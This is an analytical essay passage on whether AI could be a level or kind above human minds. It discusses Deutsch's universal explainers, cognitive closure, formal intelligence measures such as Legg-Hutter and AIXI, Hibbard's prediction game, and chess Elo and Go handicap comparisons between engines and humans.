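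Alan Turing based this idea in 1936 on a person who calculates by writing symbols on paper. In 1948 he remarked that a sufficiently disciplined person with paper, a pencil and a rubber is in effect a universal machine. Such a person can follow any program, and so can calculate anything a computer can, given enough time and paper.

The physicist David Deutsch makes a similar claim about understanding. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that humans are universal explainers, able to explain anything that can be explained. He was responding to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that some aspects of reality might be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. In a passage quoted in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, Deutsch replies that if our brains lack only speed and memory, computers can supply them, much as pencil and paper have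 done for centuries. If the missing capacity is something else, he thinks Rees is saying that part of the world can't be explained at all. According to Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, Deutsch compares this idea to returning to a belief in magic.

On this view, humans are already at the highest level of mind. The Christian Transhumanist Association's *David Deutsch & Humanity's Infinite Reach*, a summary of an interview with Deutsch, includes the conclusion that there is no categorical difference between us and any alien species or superintelligent AI. A machine could think a million times faster than we do, but it would be superhuman only in Vinge's weak sense.

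The reply to Rees about magic is the least convincing part. A theory that no human can grasp might still be a good explanation that other minds could teach one another. So Rees can accept that everything has an explanation and still deny that humans will understand it all. Scientific American's critic sides with Rees and considers his view more scientific.

The ability to carry out any computation also does not guarantee the ability to understand everything. A person who worked through a superhuman mind's program by hand would get the correct result but might have no idea what it meant. The philosopher John Searle made this point in 1980 with the example of a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without knowing any Chinese. A commenter on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* likewise objects that if calculating with a pencil produces understanding, the understanding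 must belong to the person and pencil together, not to the brain alone. Turing's argument covers following rules, so Deutsch needs a further claim about creating and grasping explanations, and nobody has defined an explanation precisely enough to prove it.

People's limitations are another difficulty for Deutsch's view. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the interviewer asked him whether every human could explain quantum computing, given that more than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level of a literacy survey, at which people may be unable to find the expiry date on a driving licence. Deutsch answered that some people have brain damage so severe that they can't do even what an ape can. But brain damage can't explain the results of a fifth of the population. Deutsch would have to say that most of these people could have learned the skills they lack but didn't. Poor schooling and a different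 first language explain some of the low scores, but it's far from clear that they explain all of them.

*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) objects that Deutsch confuses what minds can do in theory with how well they actually perform. A cheap laptop and a supercomputer can run the same programs in principle, but nobody calls them equally capable. Deutsch accepts that minds differ in speed and memory, so part of the disagreement is about whether to count those as intelligence. The rest is about how far what minds can do in practice falls short of what they can do in principle.

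### Twenty-five towns

Suppose a salesman has to visit 25 towns and return home by the shortest route. Anyone who can add and compare distances can find the answer by checking every possible route. Starting from home, there are 24 choices for the next town, then 23, and so on, and each route is the same length in both directions. The number of routes is therefore

24 × 23 × 22 × … × 1 ÷ 2 ≈ 3.1 × 10²³

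At one route per second, without a break, this would take about 10 million billion years, or roughly 700,000 times the age of the universe. The salesman is able to do the task, but he would never finish it. Even if he worked a million times faster, he would still need almost 10 billion years.

A better method helps far more. Suppose two routes begin with the same ten towns in different orders, and both stretches end in the same town. The salesman can discard the longer stretch, whatever comes next. If he builds up routes from short stretches and keeps only the shortest version of each, he needs about 2.3 billion small calculations, which would take 73 years at one per second. A hundred people could finish within a year. Michael Held and Richard Karp published this method in 1962, as did Richard Bellman, and a good student can learn it in an afternoon.

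The method cuts the work by a factor of about a hundred trillion, which saves far more time than a million-fold increase in speed would. So a mind that found such shortcuts easily could be far superior to one that was only fast, which is Vinge's point about the dog. But people discovered this method and can teach it, as Deutsch would predict. With 60 towns, a person using the method would again need more than a thousand times the age of the universe. Computers usually solve problems of that size within seconds, because mathematicians have found further shortcuts.

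### Thoughts too large to hold

We can work through a long calculation on paper, but we may be unable to understand an idea unless we can think of all its parts together. In an experiment that Graeme Halford and colleagues published in 2005, people experienced in reading data interpreted graphs in which several variables affected one another. They did worse with four variables than with three, and no better than chance with five. Halford concluded that a person can relate at most about four variables at once.

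People get around such limits by chunking, or treating a group of things as one. A driver thinks of "the brakes" and ignores their parts. As Penn and colleagues explain, chunking makes a relation easier to handle but loses the details of its structure. That is harmless if the details don't matter for the next thought. But if an explanation depended on how twenty variables all affected one another, with no way to divide them into groups, any chunk would leave out something essential.

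In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. Their proof relied on a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases. A person can follow the reasoning and check any one case, but many mathematicians complained that the proof didn't show them why four colours are enough. A mind that could survey all the cases at once, as no human can, might find the reason obvious.

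If a higher mind differed from ours in how many variables it could relate at once, it isn't clear that the difference would be one of kind, since that number could rise gradually from four to five to fifty. But a gradual rise could still have abrupt effects. If a theory had seven variables that couldn't be separated, no mind limited to six could understand it, and raising the limit to seven would make it understandable.

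### Questions that may be closed to us

The linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Colin McGinn argue that some questions may be beyond us for reasons unrelated to speed or memory. Chomsky points out that rats can learn complicated mazes, but no rat could learn a maze in which the correct turn comes at every prime-numbered junction, because rats can't form the concept of a prime number. He argues that humans have similar limits, because the inborn structure that lets children pick up a language so quickly must make other things hard or impossible for them to learn. He calls questions within our reach "problems" and those outside it "mysteries."

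In 1989, McGinn defined a mind as cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can't lead it to understand that theory. His main example was how the brain produces consciousness. We learn about our experiences by looking inward and about neurons by examining brains. Because neither method shows us what connects the two, McGinn concluded that we can't form the concept that would explain the connection. He thought the connection was natural, and that a differently built mind might understand it easily.

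McGinn's argument is vulnerable because scientists often form concepts of things that they can neither observe nor find by looking inward. Newton's successors, for example, introduced the idea of a gravitational field to explain how things move, though nobody had seen one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett also objected that animals can't even understand the questions that are closed to them. A rat isn't puzzled by prime numbers. We can state the problem of consciousness and judge proposed answers to it, so our position is at least different from the rat's.

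Dennett's reply is less reassuring about questions we have never thought of. If some were as far beyond us as prime numbers are beyond a rat, we wouldn't notice that anything was missing. Chomsky's general argument therefore remains plausible even if his and McGinn's examples turn out to be ordinary unsolved problems. But the argument doesn't establish that there is a level above ours. A mind that understood consciousness might be unable to grasp things we find easy, in which case neither mind would be above the other in every respect.

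### What would count as a step in kind?

People can learn much that they could never have discovered, so a fair test is whether the weaker mind can learn what the stronger one knows, given a patient teacher and unlimited time and paper. If it can, the two minds differ in degree, however large the gap, but if no amount of teaching helps with a whole class of tasks, they differ in kind.

Psychologists have tried something like this with chimpanzees. In the 1970s Herbert Terrace's team taught a chimpanzee called Nim about 125 signs over almost four years. Nim learned to string signs together, but his longer utterances mostly repeated the same few signs, whereas children add information as their sentences get longer. Terrace concluded that Nim's utterances had no grammar. Nim's lack of progress is better evidence of a difference in kind than his low skill at any one time, though Wasserman's point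 about early experience applies here too.

To test whether a machine is a further step above humans, we could have it try to teach us. It would first have to solve problems that humans haven't solved but whose answers we can check. Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, just as multiplying two large primes is much easier than recovering them from their product. The machine would then teach its method to the ablest people, who could work together and use any tools they liked. If they understood a little more with each extra year of study, the difference would be one of degree. If they could confirm every answer but made no progress in understanding how the machine found them, we would have reason to suspect a further step. We couldn't be certain, because a better teacher might still succeed.

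Even that result wouldn't rule out intermediate levels of ability between the machine and us. To do that, researchers would have to test a series of machines of gradually increasing ability and find that hardly any could learn only part of the method.

A difference of degree could limit people as completely as a difference in kind. If a lesson took ten thousand years, a human could learn it in principle, but nobody would live long enough to finish.

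## Can all possible minds be ranked on one scale?

A machine can be a level above us only if it and we can be ranked on the same scale, whether it differs from us in degree or in kind. Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that all intelligent beings can be ranked this way. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The number of possible goals and environments is vast, and nobody has a principled way to list or weight them. One model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but a second model with other tasks or weights would be about as plausible and could give a very different figure.

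The obvious single scale would rank minds by how well they do the tasks that matter to humans, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider unprincipled because it measures other minds by what our species happens to do well. It would be just as unfair for a dolphin to judge humans by how they cope in the deep sea.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", with unfamiliar patterns of strengths and weaknesses. In their view, an image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle isn't necessarily far below us, as it would have to be if there were only one scale. Optical illusions fool people in ways that might look ridiculous to another kind of mind, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence.

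In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly attacked the idea of a ladder of intelligence. He named eight animals, among them an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla, and observed that there is no scientific evidence for any correct way to rank them by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

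An invented example shows how weights can decide a ranking. Two systems take tests in three subjects, each marked out of 100:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 90 | 50 |
| Translation | 60 | 60 |
| Planning | 30 | 80 |
| **Average if all three count equally** | 60 | 63.3 |
| **Average if mathematics counts for half** | 67.5 | 60 |
| **Average if planning counts for half** | 52.5 | 67.5 |

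In the last two rows, the other two subjects count for a quarter each. A comes out ahead whenever mathematics counts more than 1.25 times as much as planning. We can't determine from the test results whether mathematics should count that much.

### When every weighting agrees

Now suppose a third system, C, scores 95 in mathematics, 90 in translation and 85 in planning. C dominates A and B, meaning it beats both in every subject, so it has the highest average even if people disagree about how to weight the subjects. It also ranks first under more complicated rules, such as one that penalizes a very low mark in any subject, as long as a better mark never lowers the total.

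C ranks first however the two scores are weighted, but the size of its lead depends on the weights. C leads A by 5 points in mathematics and 55 in planning, so its overall lead over A could be anything from 5 to 55 points. It leads B by 45 points in mathematics and 5 in planning. The weights therefore also determine whether C is further above A or B.

Kelly would reply that no such system will exist for the tasks people do. He predicts that no single entity will outperform us at everything we do, because a mind that does everything must make compromises, and a specialist will beat it at each task. No single machine beats the average person at every physical activity either. But a machine doesn't have to beat the specialists to be above us. It could be worse at chess than the best chess program and at translation than the best translation program, and still be better than any human at both.

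Chilson and Schwitzgebel also expect humans to keep some advantages as long as our minds are built differently from machines. They may be right, but a few exceptions make little difference to the ranking. Suppose a system leads people by 30 points on every task except one, where it trails by 60. People come out ahead only if that one task has more than a third of the total weight. Anyone who chose such a weighting would have to explain why one task among hundreds matters so much. The objection to a single scale is strongest for minds like A and B, which have very different profiles and roughly balanced strengths, and much weaker for a mind that is better at nearly everything.

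The choice of tasks on the list matters, though. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no agent, meaning anything that chooses actions, dominates any other across all environments that a computer could simulate. If two agents ever behave differently, there is a first situation in which their choices differ. Some environment leads to that situation, then rewards the first agent's choice forever and gives the second agent nothing. So even a foolish agent beats the cleverest one in some environment. One agent can be better than another at everything only on a limited list of tasks, such as those people care about, and a ranking over all possible tasks requires deciding how much weight each task gets.

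### A weight for every environment

If every environment had the same weight, all agents would score the same in some cases. For example, for every sequence of 0s and 1s that continues with a 0, another continues with a 1, so any agent predicting the next digit would be right half the time on average. A useful measure therefore has to give some environments more weight than others.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter give more weight to simple environments in their measure of intelligence. An agent receives observations and rewards from an environment and responds with actions. In their example, someone tosses two coins and the player guesses the number of heads, keeping the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, a player who always guesses one head is right half the time, and a player who guesses at random is right a third of the time. If the coins are biased, a good player will notice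 and change strategy.

*Universal Intelligence* defines the intelligence of an agent π (written Υ) by adding up its results in every environment μ that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward can't exceed 1, so no environment can outweigh the others by giving huge rewards. If a perfect run in the coin game gave a total reward of 1, the two players above would have values of 0.5 and 0.33.

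K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. A string of a trillion zeros has a short program, which prints "0" a trillion times. A trillion random digits usually have no program much shorter than the digits themselves. The factor 2^(−K) gives each environment a weight that halves with each extra bit of program length. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million.

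Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits and gives 58. Intelligence tests count only the simple answer as correct. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. If the critics are right, the choice of weights needs another justification.

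The resulting order is sensible for simple agents. An agent that keeps a table of which actions have worked beats one that acts at random. One that also remembers earlier rounds does better still, and so does one that plans ahead. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, ranks below the agent with the table because it can only play one complicated game. Legg and Hutter didn't place humans. They wrote that it is hard to know how well a person would do in complex environments unlike those our senses evolved for, and that our score might not be far above that of some learning programs.

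### A scale with a top

The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every environment it might be in, gives simpler ones a higher starting probability and drops those that don't fit what it has observed. It then works through all possible futures and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

AIXI has the best average over all environments, but it can be unlucky and do worse than another agent in a particular one. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. The player gets the money for every yes, but the stranger will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. An intelligent player sees the pattern, says yes to the thirteenth note and is shot, while someone who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and live.

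Below AIXI, the scores form something close to a continuum. An agent can raise its score by a tiny amount by improving slightly in one complicated environment. Leike and Hutter also showed that ordinary programs can get as close to AIXI's score as we like, at least if later rewards count for less and less. A program could store a table of what AIXI would do in the first thousand rounds, or the first million, and do anything after that. The table would be far too large to build, but it exists mathematically, so there is no gap between AIXI's score and the scores below it.

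*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by a Google DeepMind group that includes Legg and Hutter, relies on this continuum. Because the measure has no natural breaks, the researchers saw no need to set an exact score at which human-level AI ends and superintelligence begins. They also note that a smooth overall score is compatible with uneven performance across particular tasks.

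No computer can calculate the score, because none can calculate K. Suppose a program could calculate K, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, for any string. We could then write a second program, perhaps a few thousand bits long, that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one whose shortest program is over a million bits long. But the second program prints that string and is much shorter than a million bits. This is a contradiction, so the first program cannot exist.

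Researchers can still approximate the score by testing an agent in a sample of environments. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) set out to do this. Genewein and colleagues add that some programs are guaranteed to get closer to AIXI the longer they run, but that the simplest of these need rapidly growing amounts of computing for each equal gain in score.

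### The weights depend on a language

The length of a program depends on the programming language. A program for a card game is shorter in a language with a built-in command for shuffling cards than in one where the programmer has to write out the shuffle. Legg and Hutter's measure therefore needs a reference machine, a basic computer whose language everyone uses to measure program length.

For many purposes, the choice of machine hardly matters. Any general-purpose machine can run another's programs with a translator, so changing machines adds at most the translator's length to a program. A few extra bits make no difference to how far a million-bit file can be compressed, but each extra bit halves an environment's weight in the intelligence score. Suppose environment X has a 10-bit program on one machine and a 15-bit program on another, while the reverse is true of environment Y. An agent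 that succeeds only in X then scores 32 times as high as one that succeeds only in Y on the first machine, but 1/32 as high on the second.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the reference machine can change the ranking, but they expected little effect on highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. In 2015, Leike and Hutter showed that for any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine ranks it as close to the top as we like. They also showed that AIXI, when built with one reference machine, can rank almost at the bottom when scored with another.

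Suppose that in some environment, AIXI's first action leads to no reward ever, and any other first action leads to full reward forever. We can choose a language in which this environment has such a short program that it carries 99.9% of the total weight. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999.

Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, and nobody would choose one for a real test, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. One proposal is to allow only machines with a short translator to some standard machine. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), this only replaces the choice of machine with the choice of a standard. Another idea was to let machines simulate one another at random, with short translators more likely, and see which machines come up most often in the long run, but this calculation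 has no stable result.

This is a mathematical version of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's second model. They claim that *equally plausible* measures would disagree, whereas Leike and Hutter show only that some measures disagree, and built theirs to do so. Agents that are far apart may keep their order on every machine anyone would seriously propose, but nobody has proved this, and Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice. The choice affects AIXI's behaviour as well as its score. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI was conjectured to eventually learn to act optimally in any environment a computer could simulate, but that this turned out to be false for some choices of starting probabilities.

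Samuel Alexander's *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) proposes a way to compare agents without adding up weighted rewards. It treats environments as voters, each favoring whichever of two agents earns more in it. But a simple majority vote can produce a cycle. If one environment ranks three agents P, Q, R, a second ranks them Q, R, P, and a third ranks them R, P, Q, then P beats Q, Q beats R, and R beats P, each by two votes to one. An ultrafilter is a rule that determines which groups of voters count as a majority, in a way that never produces such cycles. But there are infinitely many of these rules, so choosing one raises the same difficulty as choosing a reference machine.

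### A scale with real levels

In *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (2011), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected that Legg and Hutter's measure gives most of its weight to easy environments. An agent that masters one environment defined by a 10-bit program scores slightly higher than one that masters a thousand environments defined by 20-bit programs. We don't judge people this way, and the rule is especially unsuitable for minds above ours, whose advantage may lie mainly in complicated tasks. Hibbard also objected that the score counts rewards from the first moment, whereas people have time to learn before being tested.

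Hibbard measured intelligence with a game. In each round, the agent and an opponent both choose 0 or 1 without seeing the other's choice. The agent wins if the digits match. It masters an opponent if it wins every round after some point. He sorted the opponents into sets of increasing difficulty, each containing the one before. An agent's level is the highest set in which it masters every opponent.

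In the simplest version, each set contains all opponents with up to a certain number of states, or possible internal conditions. A machine with one state has no memory, so its digit can depend only on the agent's previous digit. In the first round, both sides treat the previous digit as 0. There are only four one-state opponents, and an agent needs to master all four to reach level 1.

Of three agents, the first always chooses 0, and the second repeats the opponent's previous digit. The third keeps a list of the four rules, in the order of the table, and crosses out any that the opponent breaks. It then chooses the digit predicted by the first rule left on its list, or 0 if none is left.

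| Opponent's rule | Always choose 0 | Repeat opponent's digit | Cross out rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | Masters | Masters | Masters |
| Always 1 | Fails | Masters | Masters |
| Repeat the agent's digit | Masters | Masters | Masters |
| Do the opposite of the agent's digit | Fails | Fails | Masters |
| **Rounds won in the long run** | 50% | 87.5% | 100% |
| **Hibbard's level** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

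The second agent loses every other round against the last opponent. The third agent loses rounds 1 and 3 against it, but by then has crossed out the other three rules and wins every round from the fourth on. The third agent gets no higher than level 1 because it fails against a two-state opponent that alternates between 0 and 1. After two rounds against that opponent, it has crossed out every rule on its list, and it chooses 0 from then on and wins half the time.

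The same three agents' scores rise fairly evenly if we count rounds won, but have a step if we use Hibbard's levels, because his measure gives no credit for partly mastering a level. The second agent masters every opponent that the first does and one more, yet both are at level 0. Adding the two-state opponents one at a time would divide the levels more finely. Hibbard's levels are steps in the score, since no agent can be at level 1.5, but they don't show a break in the agents' abilities.

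Hibbard's measure has no highest level. For any agent with a limited number of states, there is an opponent that contains a copy of it, predicts its choice and does the opposite. For any level, there is also an agent that reaches it. Hibbard contrasts this with a test by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, which uses a limited number of environments and therefore can't distinguish between agents above some level.

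Hibbard's simplest version is also computable in principle. When two machines with limited memory play each other, their game must eventually repeat, so a tester can see which one wins in the long run. But the number of possible opponents grows very fast with the number of states. There are four opponents with one state, but up to 512 ways to build one with two states and almost 140,000 with three, though many of these play identically.

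Even so, the measure avoids weighing one task against another only because it covers a single game. Hibbard defends using a single game by arguing that prediction is the essence of intelligence. In a later paper, he and Alexander suggest telling a general AI system to play the game and using the level it reaches as a measure of its intelligence, but they concede that a system might be good at prediction and poor at other things, or the reverse.

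### Counting levels by speed of growth

Hibbard's main version limits the opponents' computing time instead of their states. The limit can rise as the game goes on, and a higher level allows it to rise faster. He suggested using the first hundred levels for constant limits, from one step of computing per round to a hundred. In the next hundred, the limit would be proportional to the number of rounds played. The levels rank agents but don't measure how far apart they are, because the number of levels given to each kind of limit is arbitrary. If he had reserved a thousand levels for constant limits, an agent at level 150 would instead be at level 1,050.

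In *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021), Alexander and Hibbard separate two ideas in Hibbard's measure of intelligence. The first is to judge an agent by how fast the computing time of the opponents it masters can grow. The second is Hibbard's particular way of assigning numbers to growth rates, which they call "somewhat arbitrary". Other ways of comparing growth rates lead to other measures of intelligence.

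Let n be the number of rounds played. An opponent whose computing time grows as n³ eventually takes longer than one whose time grows as n², even if the second starts out a hundred times slower. A scale that uses only whole powers has a step between n² and n³, but a scale that uses all powers has no steps, because there is always another power between any two, such as n^2.5 between n² and n³.

Some growth rates can't be ranked against each other. A machine that takes n steps in even rounds and n³ in odd ones alternates between taking fewer and more steps than a machine that always takes n². Some of Alexander and Hibbard's proposals therefore sort agents into classes instead of giving each a number.

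They also prove that no program can compute an agent's level in Hibbard's main version, or even which of two agents has the higher level. Imagine an agent that plays badly until another program stops running, and then plays well forever. To know the agent's level, we would have to know whether that program ever stops, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine this.

### Levels beyond infinity

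In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019), Alexander uses ordinal numbers, which include the whole numbers and continue beyond them. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after every whole number and is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on.

He represents these numbers by programs that print other programs. Each program stands for the smallest ordinal greater than the ordinals of all the programs it prints. A program that prints nothing stands for 0, and one that prints only that program stands for 1. Continuing in this way produces 2, 3, 4 and so on, but never ω. To reach ω, someone has to see that the pattern goes on forever and write a single program that prints every program in the series. The next pattern, from ω + 1 upwards, leads to ω × 2, and the series ω, ω × 2, ω × 3 leads to ω².

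Alexander conjectures that each such leap takes strictly more intelligence than the ones before. He suggests measuring an agent's intelligence by how far up the ordinals it would get if it could spend eternity inventing programs for them.

Ordinals bear on whether there could be further steps above the human, because no single rule generates all of them, although one rule is enough to count through the whole numbers. For any machine that prints only valid programs for ordinals, we can write a program that prints everything the machine will ever print. By definition, this program represents an ordinal greater than all of the machine's. So there is no highest level for machines, and going higher takes something that the machine's own rules didn't supply.

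But someone who has the machine's code can write the winning program in a few minutes without being cleverer than the machine in any other way. Alexander's conjecture is also informal. Even if it is true, a leap from one series of ordinals to the next may improve this one skill without suddenly changing what an agent can do elsewhere.

### What could favour one measure?

Whether intelligence has steps can depend entirely on how we measure it, sometimes even when the formula stays the same. Leike and Hutter describe an environment in which one first action leads to full reward forever and the other to none. If the reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, every agent that doesn't choose at random scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001. Legg and Hutter's smooth scale then has a wide gap in the middle, although the agents haven't changed.

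The choice of measure also affects how fast intelligence seems to grow. When Kelly asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil for evidence that AI was improving exponentially, Kurzweil answered that AI improves by levels, and that each further level takes an exponential improvement in computing and algorithms. Progress counted in levels would then be steady, even though the effort behind it grew exponentially. Hibbard's game is similar, because each extra level multiplies the number of opponents an agent has to master.

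One reason to prefer a measure is that it predicts results we didn't use to build it. If agents that reached level 2 in Hibbard's game could solve a whole class of other problems, while agents that narrowly missed it could solve hardly any, the step would reflect a real jump in ability and not only the scoring rule. If beating the last opponent needed for level 2 made no difference on other problems, a gradual score based on rounds won would describe the agents better. Researchers could test this by measuring agents on one set of tasks and predicting their results on another.

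The same test would show how much a single scale leaves out. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that reducing intelligence to one number loses a great deal to the extent that different abilities are only weakly correlated. How strongly they correlate is an empirical question for any given group of minds. If the abilities of some group of machines rose and fell together, one number would describe those machines well, even if it described other minds, such as those of squirrels, poorly.

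Agreement between measures would be another reason for confidence. Early thermometers disagreed too. Mercury and alcohol thermometers that matched at two fixed points could still differ in between, because the liquids' rates of expansion change differently as they warm. They put things in the same order from cold to hot, but the gaps between their readings could differ. Physicists eventually used the laws of heat to define a temperature scale that doesn't depend on any particular liquid. Legg and Hutter hoped that the theory of computation would provide a similarly independent scale for intelligence, but it has not yet settled which reference machine to use.

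## What do chess and Go show about measuring ability above the best humans?

The rules of a game like chess determine who has won, and they are the same for people and machines, so nobody has to decide how much each ability counts. Chess programs overtook the best humans about twenty years ago and have kept improving. An IQ test can't distinguish between test-takers who all find its hardest problem easy, but chess programs can play each other, and each stronger program is a harder test for the rest, so people can measure programs they can't beat.

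### Elo ratings

The physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised the usual measure of chess skill, which the US Chess Federation adopted in 1960 and the World Chess Federation (FIDE) in 1970. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point, and a player's expected score is the average number of points per game. If D is the player's rating minus the opponent's, then

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

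| Lead in rating | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

In the Elo system, the winner of a game takes points from the loser, and takes more if their ratings made the win unlikely. Players who keep doing better than their ratings predict therefore rise until the predictions match their results. The prediction formula is the Rasch model with an opponent in place of the problem, so Elo ratings form an interval scale only in the same qualified sense as Rasch scores.

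A difference of 200 rating points is a convenient size for one level, because Elo set the scale so that a player with a 200-point lead would score about 75% against the lower-rated player, and the US chess federation sorts club players into classes 200 points wide. Such a level is only a unit of distance on the scale, so passing from 1799 to 1800 marks no special change in a player's ability.

### Ten levels to Carlsen, four more to Stockfish

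AI Impacts, a group that studies the history and future of AI, puts a beginner's chess rating at about 800 in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). The highest FIDE rating on record is 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014 and again in 2019. He still leads the December 2026 list with 2804, according to Sportal.bg's *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна* (2026). Stockfish is the strongest chess program, or engine, that runs on an ordinary processor. CCRL, a group of volunteers who test engines, estimates its rating at 3650.

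| Player | Rating | Levels above a beginner |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 800 | 0 |
| Average club player, as the US federation first set the scale | 1500 | 3.5 |
| Carlsen, December 2026 | 2804 | 10 |
| Carlsen at his best | 2882 | 10.4 |
| Stockfish | 3650 | 14.3 |

Most adults hardly play chess, so the average adult is probably close to a beginner, and an ordinary club player is several levels above the human average. Stockfish is about four levels above Carlsen, who is about four levels above a strong club player with a rating of 1960. If the ratings are right, Carlsen would score less than 1% against Stockfish, or about three draws in 200 games, and the club player would do equally badly against Carlsen. Tim Urban's way of comparing gaps makes sense in chess, though it has no clear meaning for intelligence in general.

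The four levels above Carlsen are much less certain than the ten below him, because people and engines belong to separate rating pools. Ratings only compare players who have played each other or common opponents. Even two human pools can give the same player different ratings. In April 2018, FIDE rated the American player Tatev Abrahamyan at 2366, while the US federation rated her at 2473, half a level higher.

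Engine rating lists differ more. In *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, Banks (2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 in Fischer random chess, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces, and at 3829 in a related variant called Chess324. The hobby list Computer Chess Index (2026) rates the same version at 3665 in ordinary chess. Subtracting Carlsen's rating from these numbers would put Stockfish anywhere from four to more than six levels above him. The Swedish Chess Computer Association tied its engine ratings to the human scale in 2000 with games against people, but today's engines are far stronger than the ones that played those games.

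Measuring a wide gap in ability also requires players of intermediate strength. Banks explains in *CCRL 40/15 Testing Conditions (previously 40/40)* that the testers avoid matches between engines about 400 or more rating points apart. If an engine wins every game, it might be five levels better than its opponent or fifty, and the results would look the same. Without intermediate engines, nobody could count the levels between Carlsen and Stockfish.

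Adding up small rating gaps between players can overstate a large one, because weaker players do somewhat better against strong opponents than Elo's model predicts. Rating rules can also distort wide gaps. In 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, gained 0.8 points for each win against opponents rated more than 400 points below him. FIDE then changed the rule, and he lost 3.4 points at a tournament where he scored 5.5 out of 6, as Sportal.bg's *Винсент Каймер за първи път влезе в топ 5 на световната ранглиста* (2025) reports.

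Handicaps provide a more direct comparison between people and engines. In August 2014 Nakamura, then fifth in the world, played four games against Stockfish 5. He had help from an older engine in the first two and started the other two a pawn ahead, and he lost each half of the match by 1½ to ½. In 2020 Stockfish's developers estimated that version 11, on an ordinary four-core processor, could play on equal terms with the human champion using a thousandth of the time, or about seven seconds to the champion's two hours. Nobody has tested that estimate in a match, though such a match would be inexpensive.

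Ratings above the human range also show no large gaps. The top 55 engines on Banks's Fischer random list span 433 points, and no two neighbours are more than 26 points apart. Engine developers borrow one another's ideas, which helps to fill the gaps between ratings. Still, the list shows that playing strength can vary almost continuously well above the best human.

### Stones in Go

Go players measure a gap in skill by the handicap that makes the game even. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. In a handicap game, the weaker player puts extra stones on the board before the stronger one moves. If the two win equally often when the weaker player starts with three extra stones, the gap between them is three stones.

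Amateur ranks use the same unit, with one stone for each rank. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), they start at 30 kyu for a beginner and count down to 1 kyu, then count up from 1 dan to 7 dan. That makes a range of 36 stones. The nine professional ranks above them traditionally cover only two or three stones in total, so the best human is nearly 40 stones above a beginner. This number, too, is added up from smaller gaps, because players rarely use more than nine handicap stones.

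Before Go programs were strong, professionals guessed how many handicap stones they would need against a perfect player. They usually said about three, or four if their lives depended on the game. These guesses come from anecdotes rather than a survey, but games against strong programs now provide some evidence to compare them with. In January 2018, Tencent's program Fine Art gave two stones to Ke Jie, one of the best players in the world, and won. In December 2019, Lee Sedol, a former champion, won one game and lost one with two stones against the Korean program HanDol.

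These games are too few to measure the gap precisely, but they suggest that the best programs of the time were about two stones stronger than the best humans. Those programs weren't perfect, and later ones are stronger, so a guess that perfect play is three stones above the best humans now looks low, though not absurd.

Handicap stones and Elo points put Go players in the same order but space them differently. DeepMind reported in 2017 that its program AlphaGo Master was three stones stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol a year earlier. It rated the two at 4858 and 3739 Elo, a gap of about 370 points per stone. A stone is worth far less among beginners. In a formula that the European Go Federation used for many years, a player one rank (about one stone) stronger than the opponent won about 62% of even games at 20 kyu, but about 80% among the strongest amateurs. Those win rates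 correspond to gaps of roughly 90 and 250 Elo points.

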